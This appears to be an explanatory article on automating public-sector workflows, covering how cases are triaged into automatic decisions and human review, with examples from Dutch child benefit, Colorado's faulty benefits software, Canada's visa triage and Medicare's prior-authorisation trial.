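# Automating public workflows: triage, enforcement and the exceptions left to people

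## How a public workflow is automated in stages

Tax offices, benefit agencies, visa services and traffic-fine collectors each apply one set of rules to a very large number of people, case by case. An agency's workflow is the fixed series of steps that takes a case from application or detection to decision and execution. Since the 1960s, many agencies have automated these workflows, usually a piece at a time, starting with the paperwork and ending with the decision itself. Officials still handle the exceptions, which are the cases the software does not finish.

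### One claim, five stages

Deciding who gets child benefit in the Netherlands is about as simple as public decisions get. Parents with a child under 18 are entitled to it, and the Social Insurance Bank (SVB), a public agency, pays it.

A benefit claim of this kind began as a paper file. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes in general terms how Dutch benefit offices worked in the 1960s and 1970s: officials worked case by case, usually knew the applicant personally and had few detailed rules to follow. Officials still made the decisions when files became digital. Early computers did little more than print those decisions legibly, and later they also supplied standard text for the reasons.

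In the third stage, the agency standardises the criteria by replacing open ones with defined fields, thresholds and data that software can test. For example, "Is this family in need?" might become "Is the child under 18, and is the parent insured?", which can be answered from an existing database. The SVB has used rule-based software for child benefit since 1990, according to the entry *Child benefit* in the Algorithm Register, a public list of the algorithms that Dutch government bodies use. The software is a decision tree that draws on municipal population records and the SVB's own insurance records.

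The fourth stage is automatic sorting and enforcement. When parents register a birth, the municipality sends the data to the SVB, software prepares an application, and the parents confirm it. Software then triages cases, sorting them by rule or by predicted risk into those decided automatically and those sent to a person. For a routine claim, it also carries out the decision. It starts the payments, raises them after the birth of another child, and changes the amount when a child turns 6 or 12, without sending the parents a decision unless they ask for one. In workflows that concern duties, this stage includes automated enforcement, in which software detects a breach and issues a demand, imposes a penalty or withdraws a benefit without an official deciding the individual case, as with Dutch speeding fines.

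In the fifth stage, SVB staff handle claims that carry a fraud-risk tag and claims with an international aspect for which the databases hold too little information. These claims, set aside in triage, and the objections that parents lodge make up the exception queue, the cases waiting for a human decision.

The usual measure of an agency's progress in automation is the fully automated share, the percentage of all cases completed without any official working on them. Zouridis and colleagues give 77% for child benefit in 2014, and the SVB's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in October 2024, gives 90%. The two percentages may not count the same thing, because the 2014 figure seems to concern decisions on applications, while the later entry also mentions house moves and further births among the changes that software processes. The difference may still partly reflect a fall in exceptions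 over the decade.

### From the street to the system

The best-known account of this sequence is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002). It starts from the street-level bureaucrat, political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over the benefits or penalties they receive.

Officials at the Dutch student grants office once judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts. They gave girls less than boys, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

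Agencies began using computers in the mid-1960s to store data and print decisions. According to Bovens and Zouridis, automation spread further because automating one step forces an agency to standardise the steps before it. To print decisions from a template, the office had to define categories of decision. It could then assess more cases by a standard method. That method made clear exactly which facts the office needed, so it could standardise the form that collected them. By the early 1980s officials only accepted or rejected the computer's proposal, in practice by pressing a button.

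Bovens and Zouridis call an office like this a screen-level bureaucracy, because officials handle cases on a screen and the software does most of the assessing. The button also made the official an early example of a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. The weakness of this arrangement is that reviewers tend to accept the machine's output without adequate checking, which is known as automation bias. In a footnote, Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson from 2000, which found that most errors occurred where an expert system gave officials incomplete support, because the officials relied on it too heavily. Decisions with full software support were of better legal quality. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suspected that the screen-level office might be the worst of the three forms.

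In 1986 a new statute set out in great detail how student grants were to be assessed, and form processors replaced the officials. They typed in what students had written, and the computer decided the case and printed the letter. A person looked at the merits only if the student objected. From about 1996 students increasingly entered the data themselves, and the form processors began to disappear too. The agency had become a system-level bureaucracy, in which software decides individual cases and the people who design the software hold the discretion.

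The designers' discretion is easy to overlook because they never meet an applicant, but someone has to decide what a vague term means before a programmer can code it. The designers of the student grants system turned their reading of the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected that reading. A designer's misreading affects every case to which the rule applies, not just those a single official handles. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) makes the related point that discretion once spread over many officials now tends to sit with a few designers and data analysts.

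Bovens and Zouridis thought the change was largely a gain in ordinary cases, since an official's moods and prejudices no longer affected the grant. They worried about due process in difficult cases. When an agency moves from paper to software, a fact that matters to justice in one person's case may be lost because the form has no field for it. The result can be arbitrary even though nobody was biased, because the rule doesn't cover the person's circumstances. They called this digital rigidity. Their remedies included hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from a rule when the outcome would be plainly unjust, and a charter guaranteeing that a staff member would assess an individual situation on request. Both remedies need staff with the time and authority to listen.

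Discretion may not have moved so cleanly. In a 2007 study that Zouridis and colleagues themselves discuss, Jorna and Wagenaar found that operational staff kept room for interpretation and that the software merely hid it. The theory also covers only large agencies that handle thousands of cases under a legal framework, and it works best where the law has an if/then structure. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

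The later revision with Marlies van Eck, a legal scholar, keeps and extends the theory. Agencies now form chains. For example, the SVB sends its decision on child benefit straight to the agency that pays a means-tested supplement for families, and that agency's computers begin to prepare the supplement claim. Software developers have gained more freedom to propose changes and links, and data analysts, a new group, look for patterns that help decide which cases deserve scrutiny. A Dutch version of the argument, *Algoritmische rechtstoepassing in de democratische rechtsstaat* (van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis, 2018), adds self-learning systems, which were still rare in the Netherlands at the time.

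Difficult cases are harder to repair when decisions pass through a chain of systems. Once a system has stored a decision as a code and passed it on, staff may be unable to delete it after the agency withdraws it, and can only attach a note that it was wrong. Van Eck and colleagues report that a citizen can win an objection without undoing all the harm the decision caused further along the chain.

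### Who finds the exception

An exception can arise when the system diverts a case to an official or when a citizen objects to a decision the system has already made.

Some so-called hard cases go to officials because they are difficult to automate, even though they raise no great moral puzzle. The SVB, for example, gives a child's birth abroad to an official because the data are not available digitally, or because coding the correct reading of the law would be too complicated or expensive. Other cases are diverted because they look suspicious. Zouridis and colleagues report that software decides about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns that the Dutch tax authority receives each year, and that fraud-risk rules set the rest aside. The software that a tax office uses to decide which returns an official must examine is called its risk-management system. The remaining 10% is more than a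 million returns, so even a high fully automated share can leave a great deal of work for people.

An objection can also catch a case that the system treated as routine and got wrong. But the citizen has to notice the error, and parents who receive no decision when their payment changes have little to alert them. *Periodieke rapportage Tegemoetkoming ouders* (2025), an evaluation of Dutch support for parents by the research firm Regioplan, describes a gap between 2013 and 2019 in the software for the means-tested family supplement. If parents lost the supplement and later qualified again, their claim should have restarted automatically, but the system had no provision for that. The back payments came to €420 million. Anyone judging the system by the length of its exception queue could have missed these parents, because claims that failed to restart never entered the queue.

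### How an exception disappears

An agency can shorten its queue by accepting more cases as routine. Dutch parents whose child needs intensive care can receive double child benefit. They used to have to apply even when the child already had an official long-term care assessment, although they could see at once on the SVB's website that the advisory body would support the claim. Since 1 July 2024, parents of children with such an assessment have received the double amount automatically. No one seems to have lost anything, because the answer was already known. But accepting more cases as routine can also mean checking less. The Dutch tax authority creates "green lanes" for taxpayers whose record or profile suggests little risk. If a doubtful return ends up in one, it leaves the queue without anyone resolving the doubt.

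A machine can also take over the hard case itself. What that involves depends on the machine, and Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, distinguish five types:

- Hand-coded systems follow rules that people have written.
- Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, and experts can still inspect what they have learned.
- Black-box systems also learn from data, but even experts cannot meaningfully inspect the result.
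- General-purpose systems, such as large language models, start from broad training that an agency then adapts to its own task.
- Agentic systems pursue goals over many steps and act on their surroundings, for example by querying other databases.

The SVB's decision tree is hand-coded, and it stops when it cannot process a claim. A model that has learned from data will usually produce some answer unless its designers make it stop. The central problem in Alkhatib and Bernstein's *Street–Level Algorithms* is that algorithms have to make inferences in novel situations that neither the policy nor the training data readily cover. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, an algorithm given a novel or marginal case falls back on the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with misplaced confidence. It can therefore close a hard case without resolving the difficulty.

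Learned systems also complicate Bovens and Zouridis's account, in which hand-coded software moved discretion from the individual case into the design. A learned system returns something like discretion to the individual case, but the machine now exercises it. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, compares AI systems in public administration to street-level bureaucrats, and often to indifferent ones.

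Finally, the legislature can rewrite the rule so that the case no longer arises. Dutch child benefit used to limit how much 16- and 17-year-olds could earn, and entitlement was lost if the child entered higher education. Parliament dropped both conditions from 1 January 2020, so they no longer had to be checked. It funded the change by skipping that year's inflation adjustment, which Regioplan puts at 1.3%, so families in general paid for the simpler rule. This change favoured the people whose cases had needed checking, but another could just as easily abolish a ground on which claimants used to win. Zouridis and colleagues observe that governments adapt the law where necessary to match the algorithms.

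The share of cases that are fully automated rises whether awkward cases get good answers, get careless ones, or stop counting as awkward because the law has changed, so we can't tell from the share alone which of these happened.

New exceptions also keep arising. Under a general Dutch rule, families lost the means-tested supplement if one partner had no residence status, even if the child was Dutch. Nobody had foreseen that effect, and the legislature added an exception in 2022. Since 2023, a parent who flees domestic violence to an emergency shelter qualifies based on the family's actual situation, which may differ from the registers. Exceptions can also arise without a new law. A second child born in the Netherlands raises the benefit automatically, but an official may need to handle the case of a child born abroad.

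Small groups are especially troublesome to administer. The Netherlands pays double child benefit for some children who live away from home for their education. Regioplan finds three of the five eligible groups fairly easy to administer, including the children of barge operators. Young athletes are harder, because they live away for their sport and the law is ambiguous about them. For rare vocational courses, somebody has to draw up a list every year, which takes much effort and carries a real risk of error. So few parents claim that staff never develop a routine.

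Zouridis and colleagues nevertheless thought that people's discretion over individual decisions looked doomed in the longer run, although not everywhere at the same pace. Whether they were right depends on how quickly agencies remove exceptions compared with how quickly new ones appear, and on how much it costs to remove them. Once an agency has automated its routine cases, does it go on to automate the exceptions, and which ones stay with people?

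## Putting criteria into forms and code

When designers standardise the criteria, they largely decide which cases will later count as exceptions, because they choose what happens when the form has no field for a circumstance. Either the case goes to a person or the circumstance is ignored.

### How "homeless" becomes a yes or a no

Food stamps, a US federal programme now called SNAP, help people on low incomes buy food. Homeless recipients get concessions such as income deductions, which can raise their benefit. In *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Danielle Citron (2008) imagines how Colorado's real benefits software would handle an application from a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the streets. When a caseworker enters her details, the software classifies her as not homeless.

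The starting point is the statute's wording, which covers, among others, a person whose main place to sleep is "a temporary accommodation for not more than 90 days" in someone else's home. Congress set the 90-day limit itself, which makes this wording unusually precise for an open term.

The 90-day limit still needs an interpretation. When someone has slept at her sister's for two weeks, nobody knows whether the stay will end by day 90. The agency can count the nights so far or ask how long she expects to stay, and it has to decide whether the count restarts if she moves to a cousin's. A caseworker could settle these points based on the person's circumstances, but software needs one interpretation for everyone.

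A form field can leave out part of an applicant's situation. Colorado's software gave the caseworker a list of living situations that included homelessness. The woman has had two situations in a month, so choosing one from the list leaves out the other. A register entry can be incomplete in a similar way, because someone who has just lost her home may still be registered there. Fields can also add criteria, as when Colorado's software asked whether the applicant was a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for.

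Applying the 90-day threshold then requires a start date. If the form has no field for the start of the stay, the programmer has to test something else, such as whether the applicant has been staying with relatives. Citron suggests that a rule like this, which contradicts established policy, could explain the refusal in her example. Even with a start date, the threshold measures only the length of the stay.

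The last step is a line of code, which might read `IF nights_with_host <= 90 THEN homeless = YES`. In a benefits system, changing `<=` to `<` would create a new rule that excludes anyone whose stay lasted exactly 90 days. Citron makes the same slip, harmlessly, in a law review article, where she describes the limit as "less than ninety days" but quotes the statute correctly in a footnote.

The code also returns an answer without showing any doubts that arose in reaching it. Colorado's system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so neither the woman nor her caseworker could find where the answer had gone wrong.

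Criteria with exceptions can lose more when they are turned into code. The food stamp law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of benefits, with six exceptions. Those exceptions refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. Citron thinks a programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

A missing menu option can have the same effect. In 2005 Florida's online application had no option for relatives claiming on a child's behalf, which state law allowed. There was no other way to apply, and caseworkers couldn't override the menu. New York City's food stamp menu had no entry for "battered qualifying alien", a category of immigrant entitled to claim, and in 2006 a federal court ordered the city to correct it. Like the Dutch supplement claims that failed to restart, these claims never reached an exception queue.

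### Colorado's wrong rules

Colorado launched its Benefits Management System statewide in September 2004, after piloting it for only twenty days in a few counties. The system handled food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers wrote the eligibility rules into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them.

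Citron counts more than nine hundred incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. A newspaper reported the problem in May 2005, and the programmers corrected it in March 2007. Another rule refused pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Some errors favoured claimants, such as one that gave food stamps to college students who didn't work the twenty hours a week federal law required.

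Citron asked the state for the decision tables and their accompanying notes but received only the lists of corrections, so her figure of nine hundred is based on those corrections. It leaves out any wrong rule that nobody had yet found, and it may include more than one correction to the same rule.

Other evidence from the time supports the general picture. A 2005 Deloitte review found 175 distinct defects in the Medicaid table alone. In April 2006, the state auditor reported at least one error in 72% of sampled food stamp applications and 41% of sampled Medicaid cases. The error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5%. Caseworkers' mistakes may account for some of these errors.

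Citron also says that the system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The press report she cites gives a figure of up to 11,000 errors a month, or at most about 340,000 over 31 months. Her claim is plausible, but it requires an average above roughly 6,500 a month.

Caseworkers reviewed these decisions before they took effect but missed a great many errors. The standardised system also created a new class of exception, in which staff noticed that a rule was wrong but could get round it only by entering fictitious data. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds.

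The system has remained expensive and awkward to use. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 over food stamp errors, and that one moderately complex application could take a caseworker through 80 screens. Deloitte has maintained and updated the software since 2018 for $30 million to $50 million a year, according to *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) by the antipoverty group Colorado Center on Law and Policy. A 2026 law from the Colorado General Assembly calls for replacing the technology with modules built on open standards and keeping the state in control of its direction.

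### A rule blocked by configuration

Software can also steer decisions that officials formally make. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people whose disabilities keep them from working, and its examiners assess new claims in a program called the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). The SSA began introducing eCAT nationally in 2009, and every site outside Texas had it by May 2011, according to the agency's inspector general.

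Examiners must use eCAT for the first decision on a claim, as the data scientist Eli Talbert (2026) explains in the opinion article *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*. Its screens follow the five steps that the regulations prescribe, in order: whether the claimant is working, whether the impairment is severe, whether it matches a listed condition, whether the claimant can still do past work, and whether the claimant can do any other work. Each screen has required fields. eCAT uses the answers to generate a standard document, the Disability Determination Explanation, which becomes the agency's official reasons for the decision.

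Administrative law judges and federal courts rely on that document when a claimant appeals. If the screens have no place for a lawful line of reasoning, the document won't include it, and a judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the chance to consider it.

Talbert's main example concerns the last of the five steps. When medical facts alone can't settle a claim, the SSA considers the work a person can still do along with their age, education and work experience, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A set of medical-vocational rules combines these factors. Rule 204.00 covers people who can still do heavy work, and it generally leads to a finding that they aren't disabled. The SSA configured version 9.0 of eCAT so that examiners could not "inadvertently" use this rule to settle a case, but it did not amend the regulation.

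In Talbert's view, the agency had in effect adjusted a legal standard by reconfiguring a tool. The word "inadvertently" suggests a more innocent explanation, that the SSA was preventing a use of the rule that the regulations had never allowed.

Even so, the block applies in every case, and the software can't distinguish a careless use of the rule from a considered one. Without figures on how many claims ended differently, it is hard to say how much the change mattered.

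Talbert considers an immigration example stronger. Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its software for assessing detainees' risk so that the software could no longer recommend release, and one study estimated that the change halved releases.

### A family allowance without a form

Standardisation can also remove the need for an application form. Austria pays a family allowance that reached about 1.75 million children in 2019, according to the trade union publisher ÖGB-Verlag (2021). The tax office may grant the allowance at birth without an application if the family meets the conditions and the civil-status data are available (JUSLINE, *§ 10a FLAG*).

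Austria's finance ministry, the Bundesministerium für Finanzen, describes the steps for paying family allowance without an application in *Antraglose Familienbeihilfe bei der Geburt Ihres Kindes* (2019). The registry office enters the child's and parents' details in the interior ministry's Central Civil Status Register. The data then go to the tax administration. If nothing is missing, the parents receive a letter, and the money goes to the bank account already on file. Otherwise, they receive a request for the missing information.

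The law doesn't set a share of births that must be handled this way. Coverage depends on how often the data show whether every condition is met, and some conditions are hard to check from a register. ÖGB-Verlag explains that a parent must generally live in Austria in a common household with the child. A civil-status register can show who the parents are but not who lives with whom, so the tax office has to rely on other data or ask.

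The automatic route starts from an Austrian birth entry, so it excludes parents of children born abroad. Families with a foreign connection are also more likely to face questions. Some EU citizens qualify through a job in Austria, and entitlement to a similar foreign benefit suspends the Austrian one. Parents from outside the EU need a suitable residence permit, and for some children born later, the office backdates the allowance to birth only after seeing a residence card, according to migrant.at's *Wichtigste Familienleistungen* (2026). Officials also handle a similar group of cases for Dutch child benefit.

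Germany plans a more cautious version, which would begin in spring 2027 with newborns whose parents already receive child benefit for an older child, according to the government's briefing note for its spokesman (*Sprechzettel für den Regierungssprecher*). The bill before the Bundestag, the German parliament, rules out dropping the application requirement for every birth, because incomplete data could lead to unjustified payments.

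In Austria, missing data leads to a question rather than the kind of refusals that Colorado's incorrect rules produced. Software that is allowed only to grant a benefit leaves doubtful cases to a person. This protects parents from an automatic refusal but does not prevent mistaken payments.

### Who makes policy when programmers write the rules

The best argument for standardisation is equal treatment. Software applies the same rule to everyone, unlike the Dutch grants officials who gave girls less than boys. Citron accepts this advantage, along with lower costs and fewer visits to an office. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reported that eCAT improved the documentation of determinations and the training of examiners. According to the German bill, parents also avoid mistakes because they no longer have to fill in an application.

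Critics can reply that software applies a wrong rule just as evenly as a right one, as it did to cancer patients in Colorado. But one repair to the code corrects every future case at almost no extra cost, which retraining hundreds of officials is unlikely to do. Somebody has to find the error first, though. Citron points out that people noticed Colorado's failure because it was so large, and that milder distortions might stay hidden.

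People whose circumstances fit a form's fields are the first to benefit from its speed and convenience. Those benefits also give agencies a reason to prefer policies that are easy to code. According to a legal services specialist cited by Citron, technology staff in Massachusetts dissuaded officials from adopting benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

The main legal objection is that programmers can end up making policy. A US agency that adopts a new binding rule must usually publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them. Programmers who change a rule while coding it skip these steps, and the public can't comment because it can't see the change.

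*The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes wrong rules in benefits software usually to error or inattention. Citron argues that a coding mistake can still amount to a new rule, even if nobody meant to adopt one, because courts look at what an agency does. One federal appeals court found that an agency had adopted a rule in practice because it had followed a policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. Colorado's software applied its distorted rules far more often.

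Public consultation is still an odd remedy for a bug, and Citron agrees that programmers can fix bugs without it. She also concedes that agencies can't write a formal rule for every interpretation that coding involves. Her case for consultation is strongest where a designer has added something substantive, such as the question about beggars.

Agencies can also argue that a tool like eCAT merely organises an examiner's work, and US law exempts rules of internal procedure from consultation. Talbert would keep that exemption for most software. The concern arises only if officials must use the tool for decisions about important interests, its design limits lawful lines of reasoning across cases, and the result enters the record that courts review. In those cases, agencies should disclose those design features and consider consultation before major changes. This limit seems workable because it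 would not affect ordinary screen changes.

Testing may prevent more harm than consultation. Citron wants independent policy experts to write sample cases with known answers, and agencies to run them before launch and after every policy change. A sample applicant with breast cancer and an income above the unauthorised limit would have exposed Colorado's rule. Tests can only catch problems in situations that somebody has thought of, which is one reason she also wants agencies to publish the code. Texas refused to release the design of its benefits software, and the state's attorney general agreed that disclosure would reveal confidential client information. Citron replies that the eligibility rules and the logic that applies them contain no client data.

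An agency can publish its rules only if someone has written them down. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, reports that one state agency claimed its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. Such a system may have no decision table to read, and testing it on sample cases would then be the main way to find out which rules it applies.

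## Sorting cases: automatic approval or human review

After an agency turns its criteria into code, it still has to decide which cases the software may finish. For Dutch child benefit, this depends mostly on whether the data are complete. The decision is harder when the software produces only a probability, such as a 3% chance that an applicant is ineligible. The agency then has to choose how much risk it will accept before having an official review the case.

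### Two thresholds

The standard rule for deciding which cases a machine should leave to someone else comes from engineering. To design the best possible character-recognition system, Chow (1957) assigned costs to its various errors and to rejection, in which the machine declines to name a character. Chow's general rule for this trade-off followed in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets it out for two classes. If every error costs 1 and rejection costs c, the machine should answer only when the probability of one class is above 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and leaves the rest to someone else.

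A public agency's errors rarely cost the same. Suppose that a human review costs €40, a wrong approval €2,000 and a wrong refusal €10,000, and that the reviewer is always right. Let p be the probability that an applicant is ineligible.

- Automatic approval has an expected cost of 2,000 × p, which is below €40 when p is below 2%.
- Automatic refusal has an expected cost of 10,000 × (1 − p), which is below €40 only when p is above 99.6%.
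- Human review costs €40 whatever p is, so it is the cheapest option between those two thresholds.

If both errors cost €2,000, the refusal threshold would be 98%. It is higher here because refusing an eligible person does five times as much harm as approving an ineligible one.

The effect on the exception queue depends on how risk is spread among the applicants. For example, 100,000 applications might include 60,000 with a 1% chance of ineligibility, 30,000 with a 5% chance and 10,000 with a 30% chance. None is near the refusal threshold, so the software either approves each case or sends it to a person.

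| Cost of a review | Approve below | Refuse above | Cases in the queue | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 0.5% | 99.9% | 100,000 | 0 |
| €40 | 2% | 99.6% | 40,000 | 600 |
| €200 | 10% | 98% | 10,000 | 2,100 |

A staff shortage can raise the cost of a review from €40 to €200, because time spent on one file delays all the others. When the agency adjusts its thresholds to the higher cost, the share of applications approved without review rises from 60% to 90%, although the software is no more accurate than before, and wrong approvals more than triple. On these assumptions the agency is still right to automate more, because reviews and errors would cost it €6.2 million with the new thresholds, compared with €9.2 million with the old ones.

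Cheaper review sends more cases to officials. If review costs €10 a case, even a 1% risk justifies it, so every application goes to an official. A tool that helps officials read files faster could therefore lengthen the queue.

The €10,000 figure is the hardest to defend because nobody can look it up. It depends on a judgement about how bad it is to refuse someone who is entitled. An agency that counted only its own budget would probably choose a much lower figure, since a wrong refusal saves it money unless the person objects. At €500, the software could refuse anyone with more than a 92% chance of being ineligible, even though about one in twelve people at that threshold would be eligible.

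### When the estimate or the reviewer is wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Small errors often do no harm, because the decision depends only on which side of a threshold a case falls. If the software puts an applicant's risk at 0.5% and the true figure is 1.5%, automatic approval is still the cheapest choice in the first example. But if the software's estimate is 1.5% and the true figure is 5%, the agency approves the case automatically and accepts an expected loss of €100 to save a €40 review.

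*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class, which gives a better trade-off when the probabilities are wrong. The 2018 paper instead limits the share of each class that the software may pass to staff. That is probably closer to what a real office does, since a manager knows how many files the staff can read in a week but not how much harm a wrong refusal does.

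A threshold on probability also misses some of the cases that most need human review. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity from novelty. In an ambiguous case, the evidence points both ways, so the probability falls in the middle. A novel case is unlike the training data, so its probability may mean very little. An agency therefore needs a separate test for unfamiliar cases, or it may treat its most unusual applications as routine.

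The example's least realistic assumption is that the reviewer is always right. Researchers working on learning to defer drop this assumption and train software to hand a case to a person when the person is likely to do better. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) compares this approach with software that rejects the cases it is unsure about. When both handed over the same share of cases, learning to defer was more accurate, and the best versions outperformed both the human decision-maker and the software alone. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier that predicts the outcome and a rejector that chooses between the classifier and the expert. Their method needs only samples of the expert's decisions. Under such a system, an uncertain case can stay with the software if the expert would probably do worse.

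Even rare mistakes by reviewers change the thresholds considerably. If officials wrongly refuse 1% of the eligible applicants they review, and each mistake costs €10,000, the average cost of reviewing a low-risk file rises by almost €100 and the threshold for automatic approval rises from 2% to about 6.7%. Sending low-risk applicants to an official as a precaution can therefore harm them if officials sometimes refuse people by mistake.

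The reviewer's performance may also depend on the queue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets human accuracy vary with the work already done and sets upper and lower limits on workload. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), review capacity is limited, so the burden of deferring one more case depends on how busy the experts already are. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) raises the possibility that reviewers who mostly receive one kind of case get worse at recognising the other kind. An agency that moves its thresholds may therefore change both the burden and the quality of review, and then have to recalculate them.

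### Canada's visitor visas

Canada's visitor-visa system uses only the lower threshold, because its software may approve part of an application but never refuse one. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using the system in 2018 for online applications from China and India, according to a briefing note for its minister, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). In January 2022 it updated the two models for those countries and added a third for all others, so the system now covers every visitor-visa application made outside Canada.

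Applicants for a Canadian visitor visa must satisfy an officer that they are eligible, for example that they have enough money and will leave at the end of the visit. They must also be admissible, which involves security and criminal checks. The software sends complex applications to officers for a full review. It approves eligibility for routine ones, such as those from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years (IRCC, 2022). For these, an officer then checks admissibility, may overturn the eligibility finding, and makes the final decision. Since an officer works on every file, the fully automated share for visitor visas is zero, even though the software approves eligibility in routine cases.

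Officers write some of the sorting rules, and others come from machine learning, which finds patterns in past files to estimate how likely an officer is to approve a similar one. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes the rules as if-then statements that staff can read. Lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review them before use, and the system can't adopt new rules by itself. IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud.

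The department seems to trust the learned rules less than the written ones. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programmes, including the electronic travel authorisation, in which software can approve an entire application. Both use only rules developed by officers. Where the department uses learned rules to approve eligibility, an officer still makes the final decision.

IRCC also routinely checks that the tools' results are consistent with those of applications officers review in full. This check is useful, but it measures agreement with officers, so software that copies them will pass even if they have been too strict with some group of applicants.

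IRCC reported in 2022 that the system made assessing routine files 87% faster. That figure covers the easiest files and doesn't measure how long other applicants waited.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, compares the official account with what applicants wrote online. The official documents were an impact assessment, which is a questionnaire the government requires for automated decision systems, and a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. The assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate but its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only approves applications. The peer reviewers praised the decision-tree model for its transparency and endorsed retraining it every three months. They also suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it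 was easier to explain.

To study the applicants' side, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. One poster described a friend who was refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours on the grounds of insufficient finances, although he had reported C$1,500 for the stay. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but feared that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. Others compared waiting times, and one reported that the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390.

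Das and colleagues conclude that auditors can understand the system but applicants can't, and that the impact assessment overlooks the harm done by waiting. They also note that the assessment refers to bias testing by gender but has little on nationality or wealth, which the applicants worried about most.

The posts are weak evidence about the triage. Only about 5% (roughly 160) were in the groups about visitor visas, and applicants could not know how the software had sorted their files. Officers refused the applications, and people presumably guessed at the right bank balance before 2018 too. The criticism of the impact assessment is stronger because it rests on the document itself, in which only nine of the 65 risk questions require a long answer.

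The worked example also left out the cost of waiting, since the €40 covered only the agency's costs. If the delay costs an applicant another €60, a review costs €100 in total, and the threshold for automatic approval should rise from 2% to 5%. Counting applicants' time therefore favours approving more of them automatically, at least where the software can't refuse anyone.

According to the impact assessment, officers don't learn the triage rules or the results of the software's analysis, which should limit automation bias. But an officer who has to assess eligibility from scratch can presumably work out that the software didn't approve it. IRCC says it trains officers not to treat this as a reason to refuse.

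A shortage of officers can also widen the gap between groups of applicants. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, model a service that ranks categories of people and serves everyone in one category before starting on the next. A hypothetical visa office might have two categories of 100 applicants each, with 90 people from group A and 10 from group B in the first, and the reverse in the second. If officers can handle 150 files in a month, 95% of group A and 55% of group B get an answer that month. If they can handle only 100, the shares fall to 90% and 10% under the same ranking. The paper is about scarce goods such as housing, whereas a late visa is usually better than none, so the model applies only partly to visas.

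### Medicare pays for refusals

The United States is testing a triage system in which private companies earn money by turning requests down. Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some people with disabilities, has traditionally paid for most treatment without approving it in advance. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model introduces advance approval, known as prior authorisation, for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced the six-year trial in *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). The trial began on 1 January 2026 and applies to treatment from 15 January.

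Medicare's WISeR trial covers 13 services, including epidural injections for back pain, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* also lists skin substitutes, electrical nerve stimulation and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. CMS says these services have been a source of fraud, waste and inappropriate use and can harm patients. The trial excludes emergency care.

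One technology company handles each state. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains that doctors can ask the company for approval before treatment or treat the patient first. If they treat first, Medicare's usual claims contractor holds the claim until the company has reviewed it. The company normally has three days to answer a request made in advance. CMS wants "auto-approvals" of these requests wherever possible but, as in Canada, software may not refuse them on its own. A clinician must review every request that the company turns down and every claim that arrives after treatment.

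The requirement may not cover every unsuccessful request. CMS applies it to what it calls a non-affirmation, and the guide lists dismissal as a separate outcome. The company first checks basic points, such as whether the request names a valid patient and comes from a provider in its state. Failing these checks could delay treatment without counting as a refusal.

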